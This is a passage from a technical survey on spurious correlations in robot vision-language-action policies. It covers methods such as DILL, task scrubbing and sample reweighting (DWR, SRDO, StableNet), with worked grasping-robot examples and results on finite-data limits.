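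The method cannot work if the policy relies entirely on the viewpoint, because erasing the object then changes nothing, so the ratio is 1 for every action and the corrected policy is identical to the original. Fang and colleagues' remedy has the same limit because it amplifies the difference between the actions predicted with and without the instruction. Without extra training, it raised π0.5's success rate on new instructions from 13.2% to 16.8%, but OpenVLA-OFT, which hardly responded to those instructions, improved only from 0.4% to 0.9%.

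### Predicting a future without the background

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, change what the policy learns. Their method, DILL, has two stages:

1. Two encoders learn from short video clips that software has altered in viewpoint, background, camera properties or image quality. The task encoder learns to give the same clip similar representations under different alterations. The domain encoder learns to give different clips similar representations under the same alteration. A penalty discourages correlation between the two encoders' outputs.
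2. The VLA learns to predict the task encoder's representation of the next few frames, and chooses its actions from this prediction together with a representation of the present. A similar penalty discourages the latter from correlating with the domain encoder's output.

The robot needs neither encoder after training. The separation depends on being able to vary the viewpoint while keeping the clip fixed, and factors that always vary together are much harder to disentangle.

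On the LIBERO test with swapped viewpoints, an ordinary VLA had a success rate of 0 and a shortcut degree of 0.73. Predicting the future with a standard video encoder hardly helped (0 and 0.65). Predicting the task encoder's representation of the future instead gave 0.44 and 0.06, and penalising the representation of the present as well gave 0.58 and 0.05. On a real robot, using the task encoder's representation of the present instead of the future also eliminated the shortcut, so the gain there came from ignoring the domain rather than from prediction. Predicting the future still helped somewhat when lighting, background or clutter changed.

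Kim and colleagues also used LIBERO-Plus, which adds visual disturbances to LIBERO. The table shows success rates as percentages. OpenVLA-OFT was the strongest of the published models they compared.

| Model | Original | Camera | Lighting | Background | Sensor noise | Average of the four disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 | 57.7 |
| Ordinary VLA with DILL's altered data | 82.0 | 39.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 6.3 | 38.2 |
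| DILL | 81.6 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |

DILL's average is 11.4 points above OpenVLA-OFT's, but DILL does worse on undisturbed scenes and under changes of lighting and background. Its lead comes from tests with camera changes and noise, which resemble the alterations in its training data. The comparison with the ordinary VLA is more informative because both models trained on the same altered images. The 31-point difference between them shows that training on varied images was not enough without an objective that specified what the model should ignore.

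### Making visual cues unstable

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, asked why VLAs trained on identical data differ. They repeated the two-task LIBERO experiment with swapped viewpoints, and replaced the backbone of SmolVLA, a small model, while keeping the rest of its design. The original SmolVLA never took the shortcut, but the version with π0's backbone often did. A version with Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best general benchmark scores of the backbones they tried, often did too, so neither size nor general ability predicted whether a model avoided the shortcut. Although the original SmolVLA avoided it, the model still failed about 90% of the swapped trials with the most distant viewpoints.

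Gerigk and colleagues blocked the flow of information at chosen layers and found that images shift the representation of the action towards the cue in early layers. In SmolVLA, later layers use the instruction to shift it back, but this correction is weak or absent in models prone to the shortcut.

Their remedy, task scrubbing, trains a classifier to identify the task from the visual features, while training the features to make the classifier fail. Wen and colleagues' adversarial method does much the same for past actions. The table gives percentages for the most distant viewpoints, averaged over three training runs. The shortcut rate is the share of swapped trials in which the robot attempted the wrong task. SmolVLA-V1 is SmolVLA with an older backbone.

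| Model | Swapped success, plain | Swapped success, scrubbed | Shortcut rate, plain | Shortcut rate, scrubbed | Familiar success, plain | Familiar success, scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 74 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4 | 64 | 45 | 0 | 37 | 66 |
| MiniVLA | 0 | 26 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 44 |
| π0 | 0 | 48 | 99 | 0 | 70 | 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 | 28 | 100 | 28 | 66 | 45 |

With π0.5, the method worked in two of three runs, but the third kept a shortcut rate of about 90%. In a real-robot experiment, the robot had to place a cup on the left or right, and both the cup's colour and the background matched the task in training. SmolVLA-V1's success rate in the swapped test rose from 0% to 100% with the method, based on one training run per condition.

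Scrubbing does not remove the cue, because a simple classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task from the visual features. Gerigk and colleagues think the features keep changing during training, and that this makes the instruction the more dependable signal. Scrubbing may also penalise useful information. Xing and colleagues left only one bowl in each LIBERO scene. In such scenes the bowl's position reveals the task as reliably as the viewpoint does, but the robot needs to know that position to reach the bowl.

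The tests involved only two tasks, and Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength of the scrubbing partly by how well it worked in the swapped test, which an engineer who doesn't know which cue will fail could not do. Relying more on language doesn't always help either. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes VLAs that respond to an instruction with a familiar movement to a location from training, regardless of where the object is now.

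### Does more data solve the problem?

Despite pretraining on large datasets, π0 and π0.5 still picked up the viewpoint cue when researchers fine-tuned them on a few correlated tasks. Pretraining did have some benefit, as models with pretrained action experts started out more responsive to language in Gerigk and colleagues' experiments.

Most studies that find gains from scale also increase variety. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that new environments and objects helped more than additional demonstrations in the same ones. According to the summary in *HubEgo-100K* (2026), the benefit of more demonstrations levelled off at about 50 per environment-object pair, while 32 such pairs gave about 90% success in new settings. The same summary describes a study that kept the number of samples fixed and spread them over 3 to 104 locations. Performance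 in unseen homes generally improved with the number of locations, so the gain cannot have come from the amount of data.

The evidence for viewpoints is similar. *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026) compared policies trained on 25 demonstrations of picking up a can. The policy trained from one viewpoint succeeded in 54% of trials from that viewpoint, but in only 5% and 7% from two others. The policy trained on the same demonstrations seen from five viewpoints succeeded in 66% to 77% of trials from each of the three. Adding simulated environments also helps, but in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), going from 100 to 10,000 environments raised the success rate at new perspectives from 27% to only 43%.

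Variety helps more with some factors than with others. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, kept the number of demonstrations fixed and found that broad variety worked best for viewpoint and appearance. For differences in arm and gripper shape, recording different robots performing the same task in the same way helped more. Changing only the composition of the data this way improved transfer between real robots by an average of 22.5% over large unpaired datasets.

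The size of a dataset is a poor guide to the share of task and viewpoint combinations it covers. Suppose ten laboratories each film ten different tasks, and each laboratory has its own viewpoint. Together they cover 100 of the 1,000 possible combinations, or 10%. If each laboratory records twice as many episodes of the same tasks from the same viewpoint, the share stays at 10%. If an eleventh laboratory adds ten new tasks from a new viewpoint, the dataset covers 110 of 1,210 combinations, or 9.1%, so it is larger but more fragmented. If the original ten laboratories instead also film each of their tasks from one other laboratory's viewpoint, the share doubles to 20%. Engineers can also select the best existing demonstrations, for instance with influence functions, which estimate how each demonstration affects the policy, but selection cannot add combinations that nobody recorded.

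## Reweighting data to decorrelate features, and what has been proved about it

If a dataset contains every combination of features, but in uneven proportions, an engineer can balance it without recording anything new. Sample reweighting multiplies the loss on each demonstration by a number, its sample weight, so that rare combinations count for more in training and common ones for less. (A sample weight has nothing to do with an object's weight in kilograms.)

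### Balancing 100 demonstrations

Suppose the grasping robot has 100 demonstrations, in which each object is heavy or light and stands on a low or high shelf.

| Object and shelf | Demonstrations | Sample weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, low | 45 | 0.556 | 25 |
| Heavy, high | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Light, low | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Light, high | 45 | 0.556 | 25 |

Half the objects are heavy and half stand low, so independence requires each combination to have a share of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The sample weight is this share divided by the actual one, which gives 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.556 for the common combinations and 0.25/0.05 = 5 for the rare ones. In general,

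w(x₁, x₂) = P(x₁)P(x₂) / P(x₁, x₂).

Reweighting changes the correlation between weight and height from −0.8 to 0, and height stops predicting force. If the expert applies 2 units of force to heavy objects and 1 to light ones, the average force before reweighting is 1.9 units on low shelves and 1.1 on high shelves. After reweighting, it is 1.5 on both.

This need not change the policy, however. Force depends only on the object's weight, so a linear policy that is given both features has a height coefficient of zero even without the sample weights. In this symmetrical table, least squares returns the same height coefficient with and without the sample weights, whatever forces the expert applies. In both cases, the coefficient is the simple average of two differences in force between high and low shelves, one for heavy objects and one for light objects.

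Reweighting does make a difference if training stops early. With the sample weights, gradient descent no longer learns faster along the direction where the two cues agree, and if the coefficients start at zero, the coefficient on height stays at zero.

### When reweighting changes the fitted rule

Reweighting matters more when the policy cannot express the right rule, as with the crates of 1, 2 and 3 kg that need 1, 4 and 9 units of force. In the original example, the 3 kg crate never stood on the upper shelf, and reweighting cannot add missing demonstrations. Suppose instead that each crate has 30 demonstrations, 27 on its usual shelf and 3 on the other.

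Ordinary least squares then gives height a coefficient of −0.71. Since 57 of the 90 demonstrations are on the upper shelf, making height independent of crate requires a weighted count of 19 on the upper shelf and 11 on the floor for each crate. The sample weights therefore range from 11/27 ≈ 0.41 for the heaviest crate on the floor to 19/3 ≈ 6.3 for the same crate on the upper shelf. Weighted least squares with these weights gives height a coefficient of exactly zero.

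The reweighted policy's forces of 0.67, 4.67 and 8.67 units are still slightly wrong, but the shelf no longer affects them. Its mean squared error is 0.22 in the original warehouse, compared with 0.16 for the ordinary policy. If every crate's usual shelf changes, the reweighted policy's error stays at 0.22 and the ordinary policy's rises to 0.66.

Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, show how correlation magnifies this kind of misfit. Suppose the right rule differs from a linear one by at most δ. Even with infinite data, the error in the fitted slopes can then be as large as

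δ/γ,

where γ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, or the variance along the direction in which the data vary least. For two standardised features with correlation ρ, γ² is 1 − |ρ|. At ρ = −0.99 the error in the slopes can be ten times the misfit, and with uncorrelated features it is at most equal to the misfit. If δ is zero, there is no such error for reweighting to remove.

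### Computing sample weights for many features

Counting is enough to compute the sample weights for two features with two values each. With dozens of continuous features, almost every combination occurs once or never, so the weights have to come from an optimisation or a fitted model.

Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, propose Decorrelated Weighting Regression (DWR), which looks for sample weights that minimise

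Σ over i ≠ j of Cov_w(X_i, X_j)²,

where Cov_w is the covariance computed with the sample weights. Many sets of sample weights can bring this sum close to zero, so the method also limits their mean square, which favours even ones. It keeps their average near 1, since setting them all to zero would otherwise be a solution.

DWR requires only zero covariance because independence is much harder to achieve. Independence would require E[X_i^a X_j^b] = E[X_i^a]E[X_j^b] for all positive integers a and b. An engineer can add squares and other powers to the list of features, but the basic version would not detect that the stretch of the robot's cable depends on the joint's angle, because the two are uncorrelated.

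Kuang and colleagues tested DWR on simulated data with ten features. Five determined the target, partly through a product of three features, a term the linear model left out. The researchers created a spurious correlation by preferentially keeping examples in which one of the five irrelevant features was close to the target's noise-free value. With 2,000 examples, the absolute coefficients on the irrelevant features added up to 0.332 under ordinary least squares and 0.077 under DWR. DWR also reduced the average error across test environments from 0.514 to 0.473, and its standard deviation from 0.090 to 0.012.

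DWR did worse than ordinary regression when the test data had much the same correlation as the training data. The reweighted policy also did worse in the original warehouse, for the same reason. Kuang and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained on one US state and predicted air pollution from the weather in ten. DWR had larger errors than ordinary regression where the weather resembled that of the training state, and smaller errors where it differed more. However, they had chosen DWR's settings with data from four states, so not all the other states were new to it.

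The method of Shen and colleagues, called SRDO, aims at independence directly:

1. It builds artificial examples by drawing each feature's value at random from that feature's column in the dataset. This keeps how often each value occurs but breaks every link between features.
2. It trains a classifier to tell the artificial examples from the real ones.
3. It gives each real example a sample weight equal to the classifier's odds that the example is artificial, then rescales the sample weights to average 1.

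For the 100 demonstrations, the artificial data would contain about 25 heavy objects on high shelves, and the real data contains 5. An accurate classifier would therefore give that combination a 25/30 probability of being artificial, which is odds of 5 to 1 and gives the same sample weight as before.

In simulations with 10,000 examples and pairs of features correlated at 0.9, SRDO lowered the total error in the coefficients from 3.17 to 2.76, but it brought no such gain with 500 examples. Shen and colleagues also trained models to predict house prices in King County, in the US, using houses built between 1900 and 1919. SRDO did about as well as other regression methods on houses built up to about 1940 and much better on later ones.

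### Random Fourier features

A neural network's features change during training and often depend on each other nonlinearly. *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) addresses both difficulties with StableNet, which reweights images according to the features an encoder computes from them.

To detect nonlinear dependence, StableNet passes each feature x through several random Fourier features, which are functions of the form

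h(x) = √2 cos(ωx + φ).

It draws ω from a standard normal distribution and φ uniformly between 0 and 2π, so each function is a wave with a random wavelength and starting point. According to *Adaptive Random Fourier Features Training Stabilized By Resampling* (2024), Rahimi and Recht introduced these functions to approximate the kernels of support vector machines quickly. A sum of enough waves can approximate almost any curve. So if no wave of one feature correlates with any wave of another, no curve of the first feature correlates with any curve of the second, which means the features are independent.

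In the cable example, if the joint's angle is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, the stretch is 1, 0 or 1 respectively, and the covariance of angle and stretch is zero. But with ω = 1 and φ = 0, both the angle and the stretch become 0.76, 1.41 and 0.76, and the covariance of these transformed values is 0.09.

Zhang and colleagues consider five waves per feature enough in practice. This gives 25 covariances for every pair of features, and StableNet chooses the sample weights that minimise the sum of their squares over all pairs. The paper's printed formula multiplies both features by the sample weight before taking the covariance, whereas a weighted covariance uses the sample weight only once. If an engineer applied the printed formula directly to weight and height in the 100 demonstrations, with each feature coded as +1 or −1, sample weights of 0.83 and 2.5 would bring the result to zero but leave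 a correlation of −0.5.

StableNet alternates between updating the sample weights and training the network with them. Each training step uses only a small batch of images, so StableNet also keeps smoothed copies of the features and sample weights from earlier batches, which makes the results less variable.

One test used pictures in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The networks trained on three styles, with five times as many pictures in one style as in each of the others, and were tested on the fourth. StableNet's average accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 72.9% for an ordinary network. When the three training styles were equally common, a method that does not reweight the data did slightly better than StableNet, with 85.2% against 84.7%. In another test, 95% of the training images of each digit had the same kind of background, and in the test images that background mostly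 appeared with a different digit. StableNet scored 75.5% and an ordinary network 66.1%.

Researchers still combine random Fourier features with sample weights. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) uses them to remove data from trained models.

### What ideal sample weights achieve

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, explain why these methods can work. They start from the stable variables, the smallest set S of features for which

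E[Y | S] = E[Y | X],

where Y is the target, here the expert's action, and X contains all the observed features. For the robot's grip, if the scale is exact, S contains only weight.

Xu and colleagues prove that weighted least squares gives a coefficient of zero to every feature outside this set, provided the data are infinite and the sample weights make all features independent. The main step is short. Let the average force for an object of weight W be f(W), where f may be curved. If height is independent of weight under the sample weights, then

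Cov_w(H, F) = E_w[H·f(W)] − E_w[H]·E_w[f(W)] = 0.

Height is also uncorrelated with the other features, so its coefficient is Cov_w(H, F)/Var_w(H), which is zero. This argument does not require f to be a straight line, so the sample weights removed the shelf's influence on the three crates even though the policy had the wrong shape.

The proof assumes that every combination of feature values can occur. If H = −W for every object, heavy objects never stand high, so no sample weights can make the two features independent. Combinations that are possible but extremely rare satisfy the assumption but need extremely large sample weights.

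It also requires joint independence, not just pairwise independence. Suppose the right torque for the shoulder motor includes the product m·r, where m is +1 for heavy crates and −1 for light ones, and r is +1 for far crates and −1 for near ones. All four combinations are equally common. Each crate also has a label C of +1 or −1 that equals m·r in 90% of demonstrations. C is independent of m and independent of r, so DWR and StableNet would have nothing to correct. But a linear policy cannot compute m·r from m and r, so least squares gives C a coefficient of 0.8. Sample weights that make C independent of m and r jointly, which SRDO aims for, would reduce this coefficient to zero.

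Perfect sample weights and infinite data are the least realistic assumptions. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) notes that finite samples hardly ever allow a method to learn the ideal sample weights, and *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025) that both DWR and SRDO reduce the effective sample size too much. (Xu and colleagues further require the weighted features to average zero, but only because their regression has no constant term.)

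The guarantee for relevant features is weaker. Xu and colleagues prove that, for each stable variable, some ideal sample weights give it a nonzero coefficient, but others may not. For example, if the right correction depends on the square of a joint's angle, and left and right turns are equally common, a linear policy gives the angle a coefficient of zero. Xu and colleagues call such failures very rare, but a robot with symmetrical joints could easily produce one.

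A zero coefficient shows which feature to leave out, but the linear policy may still be poor. Xu and colleagues therefore used the weighted regression only to choose features. They started with ten candidates, five of them stable, kept the five with the largest coefficients, and trained a small neural network on those. With 10,000 examples, DWR and SRDO identified the stable features better than eight other selection methods. When the target depended on the features in a complicated way and the spurious correlation was strong, DWR failed and SRDO did much better.

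The theorem does not cover StableNet, which trains a deep network on the reweighted loss. If a network can fit every demonstration exactly, its minimum loss is zero under any positive sample weights. The weights can then affect only which of the many perfect fits training reaches.

The result from Xu and colleagues also doesn't fully cover DWR as Kuang and colleagues designed it. Xu and colleagues assume that the sample weights depend only on the features. But DWR adjusts the sample weights and the coefficients together to reduce the prediction error, so it can also lower the loss by giving small sample weights to the demonstrations it predicts badly.

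### The error with finite data

Xu and colleagues also bound the squared distance between the coefficients estimated from a finite dataset and the ideal ones. An irrelevant feature has an ideal coefficient of zero, so the bound limits the square of its estimated coefficient. The bound is the sum of three terms, plus a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/n.

| Source of error | Term |
|---|---|
| Noise in the expert's actions | 4δσ²(d + 2√(td) + 2t) / (nΛ′) |
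| Misfit of the linear policy | 8δB²C²(1 + ε)(1 + √(8t))² / (nΛ′²) |
| Inaccurate sample weights | 4ε²M / Λ′² |

Here n is the number of demonstrations, and δ is now an upper limit on the estimated sample weights. The largest weight in the 100 demonstrations is 5, and it would be 25 if only one object in 50 stood on the unusual shelf. The bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − 3e^(−t), which is about 98% for t = 5.

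In the noise term, σ measures how much the expert's actions vary for the same features, and d is the number of features. In the misfit term, B is an upper bound on the length of the feature vector, and C is the largest gap between the correct average action and the linear policy's action. Both terms shrink in proportion to 1/n.

The term for inaccurate sample weights does not explicitly contain n. Its main factor, ε², is the mean squared difference between the estimated and ideal weights, and M is a constant that depends on the data and the ideal weights. More demonstrations reduce this error only if they make the estimated weights more accurate.

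All three terms have Λ′ in the denominator, which is

Λ′ = Λ − ε√(E‖X‖⁴),

where Λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance matrix. Λ′ must be positive, so the bound applies only if the sample weights are already fairly accurate. It also requires n to be large enough, and the necessary number rises with δ. An engineer can rarely check these conditions, because computing ε requires the ideal sample weights.

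### Why reweighting cannot correct a noisy scale

Even ideal sample weights have a limit that no amount of data removes. If they depend only on the observed features x, they leave the relation from features to action y unchanged:

P_w(y | x) = w(x)P(x, y) / Σ_y′ w(x)P(x, y′) = P(y | x).

The factor w(x) cancels. In the 100 demonstrations, all five heavy objects on high shelves receive the same sample weight, so the mixture of forces among those five does not change.

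For the robot with the noisy scale, this means that height keeps its coefficient. The robot reads M = W + ε, where ε is now the error of the scale, and the best linear policy was 0.28M − 0.65H. Suppose all the quantities are normally distributed. That policy is then also the average force for every combination of M and H, so

F = 0.28M − 0.65H + e,

where the remainder e averages zero for each combination. Multiplying by any sample weight w(M, H) preserves this, and therefore

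E_w[M·e] = 0 and E_w[H·e] = 0.

These are the two equations that define the weighted least-squares solution. The coefficients are therefore 0.28 and −0.65 under all such sample weights, including those that make M and H independent. (The only exception is sample weights that leave M and H perfectly correlated, in which case the solution is not unique.)

Height still helps predict F because it carries information about the object's weight that the scale's reading lacks. It is a stable variable by Xu and colleagues' definition, since E[F | M, H] differs from E[F | M]. But their results concern covariate shift, in which only the distribution of the inputs changes. When the scale is noisy, rearranging the shelves also changes how F depends on M and H. Kuang and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that all relevant features are observed.

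An engineer who knows the true weights during training, perhaps from a packing list, can compute the sample weights from W and H instead of M and H. Making W and H independent also makes H independent of the scale's reading, because the scale's errors are unrelated to the shelf. Weighted least squares then gives coefficients of 0.67 and 0, the same as those of the policy that ignores height. The robot does not need the packing list once it is in use.

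The table compares the coefficient on height in the three situations, assuming enough data and training.

| Situation | Coefficient on height, ordinary | Coefficient on height, observed features made independent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scale, policy can express the right rule | 0 | 0 |
| Exact scale, linear policy for a curved rule (three crates) | −0.71 | 0 |
| Noisy scale | −0.65 | −0.65 |

Reweighting is unnecessary in the top row, helps in the middle row and cannot help in the bottom row. An engineer who sees only a large coefficient on height cannot tell the middle row from the bottom one, but could do so by applying accurate sample weights. If the coefficient remains after reweighting, height provides information that the other features do not.

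### Decorrelating features to learn faster

In *Efficient decorrelation of features using Gramian in Reinforcement Learning*, Mavrin, Graves and Chan (2019) decorrelate features for a different purpose, to help an agent learn from less experience. They penalize correlations between the features in the network's last hidden layer and leave the data unweighted.

Penalising every pair of features directly requires a matrix with one row and one column for each feature. Mavrin and colleagues instead use the Gramian, a matrix that compares pairs of examples in a training batch. If Φ holds the features, with one row per example, the squared entries of ΦᵀΦ and of the Gramian ΦΦᵀ have the same sum. Subtracting the squared diagonal entries of ΦᵀΦ from this sum leaves the penalty on pairs of different features. With 512 features and 32 examples, the Gramian has 1,024 entries and ΦᵀΦ has 262,144.

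They added the penalty to DQN, a standard algorithm that learns to predict the future reward of each action, and DQN learned faster in 40 of 49 Atari games. They also prove that, for linear predictions, the penalty does not change the lowest error the agent can reach, because the agent can replace its features with uncorrelated combinations and adjust the coefficients to match.

This property is useful when the aim is to learn quickly, but it also means that the penalty does not necessarily remove a wrong cue. If weight (W) and height (H) are standardised, W + H and W − H are uncorrelated however strongly W and H are correlated. The policy 0.5W − 0.5H, which relies equally on both cues, is half of W − H. A robot could therefore compute uncorrelated features and still use height to set its force. Mavrin and colleagues measured how quickly agents learned, and left the effect on unfamiliar situations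 to future work.

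## Why decorrelating every pair of features fails on finite data

The formula for ideal sample weights is a ratio of probabilities, which an engineer can only estimate from a finite set of demonstrations. Huang and colleagues write that perfect decorrelation between all pairs of input features is challenging, and cite two papers. In one, Xu and colleagues mainly prove that reweighting succeeds when the sample weights are perfect and the data unlimited. Support for the claim therefore comes mainly from the other, *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* by Han Yu and colleagues. They call it almost impossible to learn sample weights that give complete independence from a finite sample, and they support this with arguments and simulations but do not prove it. Kuang and colleagues had made a similar concession when they designed DWR to remove only covariances.

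### Combinations that never occur

Suppose the five heavy objects on high shelves were missing from the 100 demonstrations. That leaves 45 heavy objects on low shelves, 5 light ones on low shelves and 45 light ones on high shelves. Independence requires the weighted share of heavy objects on high shelves to equal the weighted share of heavy objects times the weighted share of objects on high shelves. The first share is zero under any sample weights, so one of the other two must also be zero. Reweighting can therefore achieve independence only by discarding every heavy object or every object on a high shelf.

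Discarding the high-shelf demonstrations leaves 50 at one height, which may be enough to learn how grip force depends on weight. But an engineer could justify discarding them only if they already knew that height is irrelevant to the grip. The shoulder motor's torque should vary with height, so discarding them would remove the data the policy needs to learn that relationship.

A combination can also be missing by chance. If one object in 200 is heavy and on a high shelf, a set of 100 demonstrations contains no such object 61% of the time. Twenty two-valued features have more than a million combinations, and 10,000 demonstrations cover less than 1% of them. Pairwise decorrelation requires far fewer combinations, at most four for each of the 190 pairs, which is one reason to settle for it.

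Xu and colleagues justify their assumption that every combination can occur by arguing that data always contain some uncertainty. Kuang and colleagues prove that suitable sample weights exist as the number of examples goes to infinity with the number of features fixed. Their construction smooths the data, so that objects of similar weight and height stand in for one another. Neither result shows how many demonstrations a particular robot needs.

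*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* gives a sample-size threshold for a stricter version of DWR that also fixes every weighted mean at zero. If this version has any solution, it has infinitely many when there are p features and more than p(p + 1)/2 + 1 examples. For two features the threshold is 4. The 95 remaining demonstrations far exceed it, but they contain only three distinct combinations of feature values, and no solution exists.

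### Precision lost to uneven sample weights

If every combination occurs, sample weights exist, but a few examples may carry most of the total. The effective sample size measures the loss. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

In the full set of 100 demonstrations, 90 have a sample weight of 0.556 and 10 have a weight of 5. The weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to about 278, so the effective sample size is 100²/278, or 36.

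The same calculation works for any two balanced two-valued features with correlation r. The two common combinations each have probability (1 + |r|)/4 and the two rare ones (1 − |r|)/4. Independence requires 1/4 for each, so the sample weights are 1/(1 + |r|) and 1/(1 − |r|). Their average is 1 and their average square is

½ [1/(1 + |r|) + 1/(1 − |r|)] = 1/(1 − r²),

which gives n_eff = n(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.96, 100 demonstrations are worth about 8.

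Normally distributed features are worse, because they have no upper limit. Let two standardised normal features have correlation ρ, and let the sample weights turn their joint distribution into the product of the two separate ones. The average squared sample weight is the integral of [p(x)p(y)]²/p(x, y). The integrand has the shape of a normal density whose inverse covariance matrix has eigenvalues (1 + 2ρ)/(1 + ρ) and (1 − 2ρ)/(1 − ρ). The integral is finite only if both are positive, which requires |ρ| < 0.5. The effective share of the data is then

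n_eff/n = √(1 − 4ρ²) / (1 − ρ²).

| Size of the correlation | Effective share, two-valued features | Effective share, normal features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 71% |
| 0.49 | 76% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 0 |
| 0.96 | 8% | 0 |

An effective share of zero means that the sample weights have infinite variance. In any finite dataset the effective sample size is at least 1, but a few unusual objects dominate the weighted data, and the effective share tends to fall as the dataset grows. At ρ = −0.5, an object two standard deviations heavier than average, on a shelf two standard deviations higher than average, has a sample weight of 47. At ρ = −0.9, an object only one standard deviation above average on both features has a sample weight of about 3,500.

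For the two balanced features, weighting the samples reduces the effective sample size but gives each coefficient the same variance as ordinary least squares, σ²/(n(1 − r²)). With more features, weighting can be less precise than ordinary regression. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 demonstrations has five separate pairs of two-valued features, each pair correlated at 0.8. Ordinary regression estimates each coefficient about as precisely as it would from 3,600 demonstrations with uncorrelated features. Weighting the samples to make all ten features jointly independent reduces the effective sample size by a factor of 0.36 for each pair, leaving 0.36⁵ × 10,000 ≈ 60 demonstrations.

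Requiring only zero pairwise correlations helps somewhat. The most even sample weights that achieve this, while keeping both values of every feature equally common, have an effective sample size of about 340. They give zero weight to the 92% of demonstrations in which at most one of the five pairs shows an unusual combination.

DWR and other methods usually limit how uneven the sample weights can become and accept some remaining correlation. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (Fröhlich, Durst and Behr, 2025) lets the engineer set a minimum effective sample size. The method cuts the largest weights and spreads the excess evenly over the other examples until the effective sample size reaches that minimum. In the paper's simulations, a higher minimum improved prediction, while a lower one made it easier to identify the features that generated the response.

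Another option is to weight the samples toward a narrower distribution. For two normal features with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, weights that make them independent with variance 0.26 leave an effective sample size of 49% of the original. But the features then vary less, which makes their coefficients harder to estimate.

### Too many pairs

An encoder that returns 50 features has 1,225 pairs of features. Even if all the features are independent, their correlations in a sample of n examples differ from zero by about 1/√n. With 1,000 examples, the difference is about 0.03 for a typical pair and about 0.11 for the largest of the 1,225.

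Removing each of these chance correlations imposes one condition on the sample weights. For independent features, each condition lowers the effective sample size by about one example. This is because the most even weights that meet the conditions are proportional to the residuals from regressing a constant on the 1,225 products of features, and k irrelevant regressors fitted to n examples explain about k/n of the target's sum of squares. The effective sample size therefore falls from 10,000 to about 8,800, or from 2,000 to about 800. These figures allow negative sample weights, and requiring non-negative weights lowers them further or may leave no solution.

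Yu and colleagues state that DWR's loss is hard to bring near zero unless the examples greatly outnumber the features. This requirement becomes stricter as features are added, because DWR must decorrelate every pair and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of features. With 50 features there are 1,225 pairs, so even 1,000 examples, or 20 per feature, are fewer than the pairs. If an engineer also uses five random waves per feature to detect nonlinear dependence, as StableNet does, each pair yields 25 covariances, for a total of 30,625.

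Most chance correlations do little harm, because they change a coefficient by about as much as noise in the expert's actions does. DWR therefore accepts a total across all pairs that is below some tolerance. But an optimiser can reduce this total considerably and still leave most of a harmful correlation in place. With 1,000 examples and 50 independent features, chance alone makes the squared correlations add up to about 1.2, while a real correlation of 0.5 between height and weight would add only 0.25.

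Fröhlich and colleagues decorrelate one feature at a time from the others, which with 50 features means handling 49 pairs at once instead of 1,225. In a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, they compute new sample weights for each feature that a tree considers splitting on. In a neural network, they pick one feature for each training batch, with probability proportional to its current importance. They mainly aim to measure how much each feature matters, but in their simulations the forests also often predicted better on shifted data.

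### Independent in pairs but dependent together

In the earlier example, a crate's label C matched the product of m (heavy or light) and r (far or near) in 90% of demonstrations. Checking the features in pairs would not reveal this dependence. Making all three features independent requires weighting the matching demonstrations by 0.556 and the others by 5. This reduces the effective sample size to 36% of the actual number of demonstrations, the same reduction as for two features with a correlation of 0.8.

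Features can be uncorrelated in every pair and still depend on each other in larger groups. Suppose A, B and C each take the values +1 and −1, and C always equals the product of A and B, which is the exclusive-or relation up to sign. Only four of the eight combinations then occur, so no sample weights can make all three features vary independently. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and larger groups can have their own dependences.

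SRDO's classifier takes all features as input together and could in principle detect such a relation, but it needs many examples. Yu and colleagues tested SRDO on data from a randomly generated neural network, with a smaller network as the learner. With 15,000 and 20,000 examples, SRDO had higher average errors than the same network without sample weights (0.244 against 0.221, and 0.288 against 0.262). With 25,000, its average error was slightly lower (0.231 against 0.249).

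Even a single pair of features can have zero correlation without being independent, as in the robot's cable example. An engineer can capture more of the dependence by adding powers of the features to DWR's list, but has to exempt pairs made from the same feature. For example, X and X³ always rise together, so their weighted covariance is positive unless all the weight falls on a single value of X.

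To decide whether height is a spurious cue, an engineer has to know whether it still helps predict force among objects of the same weight. This is a question of conditional independence, and Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that no test for it works in general when the features are continuous. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which height does not help, it also detects a real dependence at most 5% of the time. No two objects weigh exactly the same, so the test has to compare objects of similar weight, and the higher ones may still be slightly lighter. Force could depend on these tiny weight differences in a very irregular way, and a finite sample cannot rule this out.

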